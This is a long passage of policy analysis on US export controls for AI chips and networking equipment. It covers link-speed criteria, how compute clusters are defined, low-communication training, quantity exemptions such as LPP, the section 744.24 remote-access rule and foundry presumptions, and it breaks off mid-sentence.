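A switch is the most obvious device for aggregating the performance of computers, but it may not fall under 4A003.g. In 2023 a commenter asked how to classify a router or switch component that exceeded the AI chip limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment and "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4", the computer category that contains 4A003.g. Taken literally, this reply excludes every switch from 4A003.g, which would then cover very little.

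BIS was answering a question about other entries, so it may not have had 4A003.g in mind. Its answer seems to conflict with the notes to Category 4, under which computers and related equipment with network functions must "also" meet the tests in the telecommunications chapter. That wording implies that exporters should check both chapters. A cautious exporter of a switch sold only for AI clusters would ask BIS for a ruling.

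The exclusion for network access controllers seems meant for network cards, but the regulations define such a controller as an interface to a network whose machines share a common medium and take turns transmitting. Early Ethernet worked this way, with every machine on one cable. Modern cards each have their own cable to a switch, so on a strict reading the exclusion might not cover them. BIS is unlikely to read it so strictly, but the definition is a poor basis for the exclusion because it fits only obsolete hardware.

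Encryption can put a card on the control list even if the exclusion applies. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Adapter Cards Firmware Release Notes v28.47.1026* (2025) describe a 400-gigabit card with built-in hardware for three common encryption methods. Such a card may fall under the encryption entries in Category 5, Part 2, and BIS mentioned the same possibility for switches. Whether it is controlled can therefore depend on a security feature that does not affect how well the card supports training.

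An ordinary copper cable contains no electronics, so it is passive and the note excludes it. An active copper cable has chips in its connectors to strengthen the signal, and an optical module has a laser and a light detector, so neither is passive in the usual sense. The same switch port may accept all three, so a data hall could contain two cables with the same speed and function, only one of which clearly qualifies for the exclusion. Even without the exclusion, a module made for general Ethernet use would be hard to describe as specially designed for aggregating computers.

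| Item | Under 4A003.g? | Other likely place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Doubtful, given BIS's answer | Telecommunications or encryption |
| Network card | Probably not, as a network access controller | Encryption, if it encrypts |
| Passive copper cable | No | Usually none |
| Active cable or optical module | Unclear if made only for clusters, otherwise no | Telecommunications, if any |

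The table gives the most natural reading of the rules, but the code for a particular model depends on its features. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* lists the codes the company applies to its own products, with any BIS ruling, for information only and without a warranty. An exporter who relies on a wrong code from that list has still misclassified the product.

Internal and external connections are harder to tell apart in rack-sized machines. The 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 sit in 18 separate trays, and further trays of switches connect them. If the rack is one computer, the switch trays are internal and the note excludes them. If each tray of accelerators is a computer, the connections between trays are external and far above the limit. The distinction doesn't matter for a complete rack, which 4A090 covers because of its accelerators. It could matter for a switch tray shipped alone, since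 it contains no accelerators.

Network equipment can also be controlled because of its intended use, whatever its classification code. US rules require a licence for many items if the exporter knows that they are for building or running a supercomputer in China. One commenter asked BIS to exclude equipment for a supercomputer manufacturer's ordinary office network. BIS agreed in principle, but only if the equipment plays no part in the restricted activity, and told exporters to examine how the office network relates to the network used for that activity.

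Stricter controls on network equipment would probably achieve little by themselves. NVIDIA dominates InfiniBand, but many companies make fast Ethernet switches, and Ethernet is a workable substitute. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on an Ethernet network. A rule covering every switch fast enough for such training would also cover the equipment of ordinary cloud companies.

### Link speed as a property of the chip

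When BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022, it made link speed part of the definition of a controlled chip. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) reproduces entry 3A090, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate, counting both directions and all inputs and outputs, of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The chip also had to score at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP.

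The test counted links to other chips but not to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Without that exception, an accelerator's own HBM would have put it over the limit, since an A100, the H100's predecessor, reads its memory at more than 1,500 gigabytes per second. Because of the word "programmable", a company could not take a chip outside the entry by slowing its links in software if a buyer could reverse the change.

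But the entry covered only chips that met both conditions. NVIDIA reduced the link speed and left arithmetic performance unchanged. It sold the A800 in China in place of the A100, and later the H800 in place of the H100. The table adds together each chip's NVLink and PCIe speeds. PCIe is the standard connection between the chip and the rest of the server.

| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | TPP | In 3A090 in 2022? |
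|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 4,992 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 4,992 | No |
| H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 15,832 | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | 15,832 | No |

A slower link slows training more when chips spend more of their time waiting for each other. If an H100 calculates for 90 milliseconds in each training step and then waits 10 milliseconds for its NVLink connections, the H800's slower connections would lengthen the wait to 22.5 milliseconds and the whole step from 100 to 112.5. Using 12.5 percent more chips would make up the difference if the work divided evenly. Programmers can often shorten the wait by having chips calculate and transfer data at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models at its release in late 2024.

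BIS removed the criterion in October 2023. It wrote that it had learned that additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled. The A800 and H800 were the obvious examples. Both have a TPP above 4,800, so they fell under the new paragraph .a without any change to the arithmetic threshold.

The rule's commentary is inconsistent about the transfer rate. In reply to a request for a clearer definition, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS said it was replacing the old paragraph with simpler ones, and the new paragraphs contain no transfer rate. The reply appears to be left over from an earlier draft. An exporter who read only the answers to comments could have gone on treating chips with slow links as uncontrolled.

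The 2022 test excluded the RTX 4090 gaming card because its only fast connection is its PCIe slot, which is well below the threshold for connection speed. Without that criterion, the test would depend only on computing performance, so BIS needed another way to treat gaming cards differently. This is one reason the entry now distinguishes chips for data centres from other chips.

It would have been worse to let a chip qualify by meeting either condition. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* explains that the lower-tier paragraph 3A991.p did this in 2022, covering chips with either at least 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of at least 150 gigabytes per second. The chip in a large network switch moves thousands of gigabytes per second but does almost no arithmetic, so it would count as an AI chip under a transfer-rate test alone. That is tolerable in a tier with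 light controls, but it would have caused serious problems in 3A090.

### What counts as one cluster

Reporting rules that set a threshold on total computing power also use networking to decide which machines to add together. A fast connection is evidence that the machines can work on one problem.

Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, covered clusters of machines that were in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and together able to perform 10^20 operations per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C are in the same cluster even without a direct link. The word is necessary because servers in a data centre normally connect to switches rather than to each other.

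The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 kept this structure, raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and appears to have dropped the single data centre requirement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, proposed a much broader rule in its 2025 draft international agreement (Scher et al.). Chips count together if they meet any one of its conditions, and its capacity limit is only 16 H100-equivalents.

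| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | Required | Apparently not required | Sufficient by itself |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers, sufficient by itself |
| Working together | Not considered | Not considered | Sufficient by itself |

If one 400-gigabit fibre link joins two data centres with 30,000 H100s each, they are two clusters under the order but one under the BIS proposal. Each data centre can perform about 6 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second, which is below the threshold. Together they can perform 1.2 × 10^20, so the owner would have to report them under the proposal. Yet the link, shared among 60,000 accelerators, gives each accelerator less than 0.01 gigabits per second. Data centres can therefore count as transitively connected even if the link between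 them has too little capacity for training.

The order's location condition was out of date within weeks. In December 2023, Google reported that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using its own fast network to connect them.

Neither the order nor the BIS proposal, as usually quoted, specified what its speed limit applied to. Many AI servers have eight network cards for training traffic. With 200-gigabit cards, such a server is below the BIS proposal's limit of 300 gigabits per second if the limit applies to each connection, but well above it, at 1,600, if the limit applies to the whole server. The MIRI draft avoids this ambiguity by adding up the bandwidth between servers, and 4A003.g avoids it with the words "per link". Exact limits can also exclude standard product speeds. The order did not cover 100-gigabit InfiniBand networks because its limit was "over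 100", and the BIS proposal would have excluded 200-gigabit networks as well.

The capacity threshold in the order had a larger ambiguity, because it gave no bit length. Dividing an H100's TPP of roughly 16,000 by the bit length gives its speed:

- At 8 bits, 16,000 ÷ 8 = 2,000 trillion operations per second, and 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s.
- At 16 bits, 16,000 ÷ 16 = 1,000 trillion operations per second, and 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s.

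An owner with 70,000 H100s would therefore have had to report under one reading but not the other. The order didn't mention sparsity either, and counting skipped operations at 8 bits would have lowered the limit to 25,000 chips. The BIS proposal settled the sparsity question but left the bit length open. Newer accelerators also work at 4 bits, which widens the range further. A threshold of 800 million TPP would have equaled 50,000 H100s at any bit length.

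One cluster definition in the export rules uses no bandwidth figure. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). When a commenter asked whether the type of connection mattered, BIS answered that it had in mind thousands of processor cores in one location on a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, not computers connected over long distances through the internet.

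An inspector can measure a hall more easily than a network's capacity. But a volume limit depends on the building's layout, so it no longer covers the same computers if the operator spaces them more widely for cooling. It also relies on the order's assumption that computers far apart can't do the work of one machine.

### Training with little communication

Research on low-communication training has weakened that assumption. Much of it builds on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then exchange only the overall change. In simplified form:

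new parameters = old parameters − step size × average of (old parameters − each site's parameters)

The method also carries over part of the previous change, so the model keeps moving in a consistent direction. Each site then starts again from the new parameters.

The saving comes from exchanging data less often. In the earlier example, each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model needed 112 gigabits per second because it sent its corrections every ten seconds. If the sites exchange the same amount of data once every 500 steps, the average falls to about 0.22 gigabits per second, which is about 1/450 of the order's networking threshold and less than 1/100 of the threshold in the MIRI draft.

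Published results support much of this. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) summarises earlier work that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication. With up to eight copies of the model, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and it tolerated delays of several seconds. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with more than 100 billion parameters on weakly connected clusters. Its claimed 357-fold speed-up makes sense only relative to ordinary training over the same slow links, since a slow network can't make accelerators run hundreds of times faster than a good one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) extends the method to sites that don't wait for each other, so a run can continue when some of the hardware fails.

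These results call for caution. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* points out that most comparisons measure how well the model predicts text, not how it performs on useful tasks after further training. Two models with the same prediction score can differ on those tasks. Averaging also tends to work less well as the number of sites grows, because copies trained separately drift apart. A run with 100 billion parameters isn't necessarily close to the frontier, since the total amount of training matters as well as model size.

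Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that developers could spread large training runs across sites too small to fall under proposed registration rules, so regulators would need other ways to detect these runs. Rahman works at MIRI, and the finding counts against the institute's own draft. But the simulations extrapolate from smaller experiments and can't show how reliably an organisation could run such a project for months.

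Bandwidth still has some use as evidence. DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites, but the accelerators within a site still exchange data at every step if they share one copy of the model. A site that holds a large copy therefore continues to look like a cluster under the order's networking test. However, the test no longer shows which sites are part of the same training run. This matters most for a rule with a high capacity threshold, because every site can be below the threshold while the whole run is well above it.

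The test has also become worse at excluding data centres that don't train models. Rahman describes connections of 400 gigabits per second or more as standard in modern data centres, so a new facility can pass a 300-gigabit test without doing any training. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the test would then exclude older training clusters and miss more low-communication training.

Defining a cluster by shared work avoids both problems. The MIRI draft does this in its last condition, and the November 2026 export control counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. But shared work is harder to observe than a network port. An inspector would need job records, contracts or traffic logs, most of which the operator controls. A drafter could combine the two tests. Machines joined by fast links would be presumed to form one cluster, and machines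 with only slow links would be added if there was evidence that they shared work.

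## Exemptions by quantity and by use

A rule can exempt small quantities of the chips it covers. A university can't train a frontier model on eight H100s, but its licence application might take an official as long to review as one for 8,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, made licensing depend partly on the quantity of computing power because the agency mainly wanted to control the large clusters that train the most advanced models.

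Exempting small amounts requires four choices. The first is the unit: counting chips is simplest, but 1,700 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips have 3.4 times the TPP of 1,700 H100s. The limit also needs a period, such as a calendar year, unless it applies to what someone has at any one time. The drafter must then decide whose total counts. In guidance on the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that one company may own a data centre, another may own the computers in it, and others may guard or use those computers. Finally, the drafter must decide whose records prove the total, since each seller knows only its own sales.

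### License Exception LPP

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) was the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. Despite its name, it limited the total computing power a buyer could receive, not the performance of each chip. Exporters could ship up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips per calendar year to each buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries without a licence. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*, the White House put the limit at roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs and said it covered the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the number of shipments was unlimited.

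The limit applied to everything the final recipient, or "ultimate consignee", received from all exporters under the exception. No exporter could check this total alone, so the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and that the new order would not take it over. The exporter had 30 days after the shipment to send BIS the certificate. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s), and buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly limit.

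Suppose a buyer gets 900 H100s from one exporter, 600 from another and 200 from a third. The total is 1,700 chips, or 26,914,400 TPP, which is one chip over the limit. The third exporter sees only a certificate and an order for 200 chips. At 3,166,400 TPP, that order is just too small to require advance notice, so BIS might not be able to add up the three sales until a month after the last one. The system could detect a false certificate, but often too late to stop the shipment.

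A calendar-year limit also allows two years' quantities to arrive close together. A buyer could receive 1,699 H100s in December and as many again in January. After using the full limit for three years, it would have 5,097, because the exception limited purchases rather than total stock. Counting by consignee could also let a corporate group receive twice as much through two subsidiaries as through one, if each counted separately.

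Using TPP as the unit kept the limit meaningful for newer chips, allowing only 498 B300s a year. But TPP can overstate a chip's speed for some uses. By NVIDIA's figures, a B300 is about as fast as its predecessor, the B200, at 8 bits. Its TPP is 54,000, compared with 36,000 for the B200, because TPP takes the best result at any bit length and the B300 is faster at 4 bits. A buyer who trains models at 8 bits would therefore get a third less useful speed from B300s than from B200s within the same limit.

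Nobody ever tested these arrangements. Exporters would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed LPP.

### The data-centre control in section 744.24

The November rule also added section 744.24 to the EAR, which limits the computing power that a data centre provides to certain customers, rather than the chips that a buyer receives, and exempts small amounts. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries.

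The control covers the chips and computers in the AI entries of the control list, except loose HBM, together with related software and technology. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that such an item is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the control doesn't apply to companies that rent them from abroad.

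The publication also converts the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Only the capacity provided to or for covered companies counts toward the limit. A data centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company is below the limit, because those 700 total about 11.1 million TPP.

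It is less clear whether chips that are not on the control list count toward aggregate TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum for the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, while National Law Review describes it as the sum for all the chips. For example, if a Chinese company rents 5,000 H20s and 100 H100s, the total is 13.4 million TPP with the H20s and 1.6 million without them.

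"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so not asking doesn't protect an exporter. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A small supplier may find it difficult to get customer records from a large cloud company, which may have promised to keep them confidential.

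The control continues after delivery. If a data centre passes the limit two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this in writing.

Data centres that provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which prohibition these licences would lift and doesn't define "significant" here, although it seems to mean the 12 million limit. Morrison Foerster quotes the consequence of not getting a licence as "future export restrictions", which is vaguer than an ordinary penalty.

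An operator below 12 million TPP may still need a licence under an older control in section 744.23, which covers exports "for" the same companies. BIS now says that this has always included data centres where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The older test depends on a share, so it can apply to very small sites:

| H100s at the site | H100s a Chinese company uses | Section 744.24 | Older control, as BIS reads it |
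|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 (0.9 million TPP) | Below the limit | Applies, at 60 percent |
| 1,500 | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | Below the limit | Doesn't apply, at 47 percent |
| 10,000 | 900 (14.2 million TPP) | Applies | Doesn't apply, at 9 percent |

The legal basis for controlling rented computing power is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

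### Two sites of 8,000,000 TPP

Suppose an operator has two large data centres, and each rents 8,000,000 TPP (about 505 H100s) to the same Chinese company. This is less than half of each site's capacity, so the older control doesn't apply. If the sites are separate, each is below 12,000,000 TPP and section 744.24 doesn't require a licence. If they are "linked data centers", the total is 16,000,000 TPP and the section 744.24 control applies.

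The link between sites can be digital as well as physical. Almost every data centre is connected to others through the internet, so the important part of the definition is that the sites work "as a unified whole". Law firms paraphrase the rest differently. Morrison Foerster describe sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, whereas Katten write "or replicate data". Two sites that only copy their backups to each other every night clearly fail the first version but might meet the second. The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests that backups alone are not enough, but BIS could settle this with an example.

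The operator could also link the sites later by installing software that moves jobs between them. The total would then rise from 8,000,000 at each site to 16,000,000 across both, even though no chip had moved and the customer was the same. BIS would presumably treat this as a change of use that needs a licence.

Passing the limit also affects the operator's other customers. The requirement, as National Law Review quotes it, depends on what the receiving data centre provides, not on who will use each chip. The operator's next order would therefore seem to need a licence even if all the new accelerators were for a hospital in Denmark. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve that order easily, but the supplier would still have to apply and wait.

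### Adding up customers and hours

The rule is unclear about whether the limit applies to each covered company or to all of them together. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, while Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies rent 5,000,000 TPP each, the operator is 3,000,000 TPP over the limit if they are counted together, but well below it if they are counted separately.

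A separate limit for each company fits the aim of preventing any one company from training an advanced model. But 100 unrelated companies could each rent 11,900,000 TPP from the same data centre, equal to about 75,000 H100s in total. A limit on the combined total would prevent this, but it could also require a data centre to get a licence to rent ten chips each to 76 small firms. The cautious reading is that the limit applies to all covered customers combined.

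Time-shared capacity is harder to count because TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. The limit has no stated period, so a literal reading would cover a customer with access to 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) for an hour but not one with access to 750 H100s (11.9 million TPP) for a year, although the second customer gets 6,570 times as many chip-hours.

Sharing also makes it unclear how many times to count each chip. If one Chinese company uses 600 H100s during the day and another uses them at night, the chips total 9.5 million TPP, but adding up what each customer can use gives 19 million. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that customers may share computing resources and that workloads may move between connected sites. A drafter could solve much of this problem by adding a second limit in TPP-hours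 per month, which cloud companies could calculate from their billing records.

The same article also lists intermediaries as a difficulty. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts access as "for" a covered company if another customer trains models for it or provides models to it. Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 H100s and sells a finished model to one Chinese client, which runs it on its own computers. The rented chips' 31.7 million TPP might all count because the developer used them for training, or none might count because the client never uses them. The rule seems meant to cover a developer that trains models to order, but the case for covering a company that sells the same model to thousands of clients is much weaker.

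Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comments. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

### Commercial recommender systems

The new control doesn't apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a commercial recommender system. Under the definition that WilmerHale quotes, the tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content. According to Holland & Knight, it must do so based on user behaviour, transaction history or item attributes. BIS considers these functions less of a threat to national security, and the exemption spares foreign retailers and social media companies from moving harmless work.

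However, an operator can switch an H100 from recommending shoes to training a language model by loading different software. An exemption for small amounts limits the harm if someone lies about the use, but this use-based exemption has no upper limit and could cover 50,000 H100s. The exporter has to file a report with BIS to rely on it, but the report can't show that the use stayed the same afterward.

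The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s and uses them for recommendations 23 hours a day and to generate product descriptions for the remaining hour. The use is no longer exclusive, so the exemption probably fails for all 1,000 chips. If the retailer instead sets aside 50 chips for the descriptions, BIS might consider the other 950 exempt and count only the 50, which is far below the limit. This depends on whether "exclusively" applies to each system or to everything that the data centre provides to covered companies.

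The definition also excludes systems that generate new content, which Katten says includes text, images, audio, video and software. A recommender that adds a sentence explaining why a customer might like a product would not qualify. Legal 500 describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any system that incorporates a generative model. The difference is important because companies are rebuilding recommenders around such models. *Алгоритмы собираются вместе*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, describes systems that use language-model methods to predict the identifier of the next suitable item in a catalogue. These systems create no new content, so they seem to meet the definition as Katten and WilmerHale describe it, but not as Legal 500 does. A rule about use should probably depend on what the system produces, because the next software update may change its internal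 design.

Katten also point out that the rule is inconsistent about timing. Under its introduction, operators serving recommender systems can continue without a licence for only 90 days, while the regulation itself exempts them indefinitely. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its introduction, but Katten advise companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. It is also unclear whether the exemption helps a small site whose main user is a Chinese retailer, because the 50 percent test is in a different section.

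### American companies in five countries

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the November rule bases the licence requirement on who receives the chips, not on how many. A supplier needs a licence to send a single H100 to a Malaysian university, whatever the university plans to do with it. An American cloud company can receive 20,000 H100s in the same city without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

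BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The exclusion for American companies makes sense if they are less likely to pass chips on, and BIS can investigate and punish them more easily. But the exclusion doesn't account for how securely a particular company stores its chips. A small allowance for other buyers, such as 16 H100s a year, would have spared universities a licence application but also made small diversions easier.

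The exclusion applies if the "ultimate consignee or end user", or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. If a Malaysian company owns the servers in a data centre and an American company rents them, the Malaysian company receives the chips but the American one uses them. Read literally, the "or" lets either company's headquarters satisfy the condition. BIS may have meant something narrower, since the same reading would also cover an American owner that rents all its servers to foreign customers.

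Reports are due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. An exporter that shipped on Monday, 30 November 2026 therefore had to report the next day, while one that ships on the first of a month has several weeks. Setting the deadline 15 days after the end of each month would give every exporter at least 15 days to report, with little burden on BIS.

American companies remain subject to section 744.24. An American company that receives 20,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence still needs one to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

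### How much a rule can ignore

The draft agreement by MIRI starts monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP. Two DGX H100 servers reach that level. The limit in section 744.24 is 47 times as high, and the yearly LPP allowance was 106 times as high. The three limits restrict different things, but converting each into training time shows how much a single user could do without passing it:

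training time = total operations ÷ (speed × share of the speed achieved)

The table assumes that the chips calculate at 16 bits and achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The MIRI draft would limit training to 10^24 operations, while training the largest models of 2025 took several times 10^26.

| Limit | H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
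| Section 744.24 | 757 | 39 days | 11 years |
| LPP, one year's allowance | 1,699 | 17 days | 5 years |

An allowance of 757 H100s would be too high for an agreement that prohibits training above 10^24 operations, because one unmonitored owner could reach that total in less than six weeks. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 290 H100s, or 18 clusters at the MIRI limit of 16. That limit therefore leaves a safety margin in case someone combines several unregistered clusters, which low-communication training makes more plausible.

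The 12 million limit, or 757 H100s, is low for a rule aimed only at the largest models. It is also low compared with the Diffusion Rule, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". But useful models can be much smaller than the largest ones, and a company within the limit could still train a model that was competitive with the leading ones two years ago. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. With the same efficiency, a company using 757 H100s would need about five months.

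BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes far less hardware than training them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so even the MIRI limit allows someone to run it. With 757 H100s, a company could run 47 copies on groups of that size and serve many users. A quantity limit low enough to prevent anyone from running a trained model would cover individual servers, and eventually some workstations.

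Lower registration limits leave less capacity unrecorded but require many more small owners to register. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s. Five companies own 16,000 each, ten own 1,000 each, 200 own 40 each and 500 own four each. The table shows the effect of each limit.

| Who registers | Owners registered | H100s left unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Owners above 26,900,000 TPP | 5 | 20,000 |
| Owners above 12,000,000 TPP | 15 | 10,000 |
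| Owners above 16 H100s | 215 | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 715 | 0 |

If registration costs each owner $10,000 a year, lowering the limit from 26,900,000 to 12,000,000 TPP adds $100,000 in annual costs and covers another 10,000 chips, at $10 each. Lowering it again to 16 H100s adds $2 million and covers 8,000 more chips, at $250 each. Requiring every owner to register adds $5 million and covers the last 2,000 chips, at $2,500 each.

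The second step looks worthwhile for an agreement with a 10^24 limit. The 10,000 chips that a 12 million TPP limit leaves out could together perform 10^24 operations in about three days, and a tenth of them could do it in a month. The last step is harder to justify, because using all the remaining 2,000 chips for one secret project would require 500 owners to cooperate. For a rule aimed at runs of several times 10^26 operations, the 12 million limit is already low enough to record most of what matters.

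These results depend heavily on the cost of a registration. If the few companies that sell accelerators reported small sales themselves, the 500 smallest owners wouldn't have to file anything, and most of their chips would still be on record until someone resold them.

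## Items that no definition names

Exporters and inspectors often encounter items that a rule neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. Sometimes the drafters didn't foresee the product. For example, NVIDIA's A800 and H800 fell outside the 2022 link-speed test until BIS rewrote the entry a year later.

In other cases the drafters left a term unclear. Performance density depends on the area of a chip's "logic dies", but a processor die also contains static memory (SRAM), which holds data the chip is about to use. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau of Industry and Security says to count the whole die, including this memory. Excluding the memory could have changed the status of the H20, which has a density of 2.9 on 814 square millimetres. If 80 of those were memory and did not count, the density would be 3.23, and the chip would fall under paragraph .b.

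A clear definition can also depend on something the holder of the item can't observe. Foundries such as TSMC, which allegedly made chips for Huawei's front companies, manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A better definition of total processing performance (TPP) wouldn't remove either obstacle.

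### Three defaults and the burden of proof

A positive list covers only the items it names or describes. The authority has to describe an item before it can control it and, in a dispute, has to show that the item fits the description. Exporters can use such a list to plan, but anyone can also use it to design a product that falls just outside it.

A catch-all also covers unlisted items if they are for a certain use or user. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes how Lambda Research, an American company that sells optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. The software wasn't on any control list, or Lambda believed it wasn't, but customers such as Huawei's Japanese subsidiary were on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for some or all American items.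 Lambda had also kept making automatic updates available to one customer after BIS added that customer to the list.

Under a catch-all control, a fan or a box of screws can need a licence because of who will use it or how, even though no entry for AI hardware mentions it. The authority has to prove who the user was or what the use was, and for many use-based controls also what the exporter knew. The exporter has to keep checking customers long after a sale.

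The strictest default presumes that an unclassified item is covered until someone shows otherwise. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) calls the main AI hardware example a "rebuttable presumption", which the holder can overcome with evidence.

| Default | Treatment of an unlisted or unclassified item | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
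| Positive list | Free | The authority must show that it fits an entry |
| Catch-all | Free, unless its use or user triggers a control | The authority must show the use or user; the exporter must check |
| Presumption | Covered | The holder must show that it is outside the rule |

A treaty inspector might find 200 unmarked boards in a data hall. Under a positive list, the inspector must show that they are accelerators, perhaps by testing one. Under a catch-all, the inspector would need evidence of what the owner runs on them. If the treaty presumes that unidentified boards are accelerators, all 200 count as accelerators until the owner produces data sheets or agrees to a test.

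A presumption works best when the holder can reasonably get the evidence to rebut it. BIS has not always met that standard. According to the law firm Cleary, the agency told companies in December 2024 to presume that a factory had used at least one qualifying American tool to make any chip. To prove otherwise, a company that buys a finished machine with a two-dollar chip inside would have to trace the factory's equipment, so few buyers could overcome the presumption.

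### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS at first used a warning sign instead of a presumption. From October 2023, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a "red flag", so the foundry had to investigate before shipping. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could order a die just below 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with others in one package.

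The January 2025 rule instead relies on things that foundries and packaging companies can check. It applies to logic chips made with a process of the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that exports such a chip must presume that the chip falls under paragraph .a and is for data centres. The presumption doesn't apply to finished computers under 4A090 or to several of the .z entries, so it mainly affects chips going from the foundry to the designer or packager.

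The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

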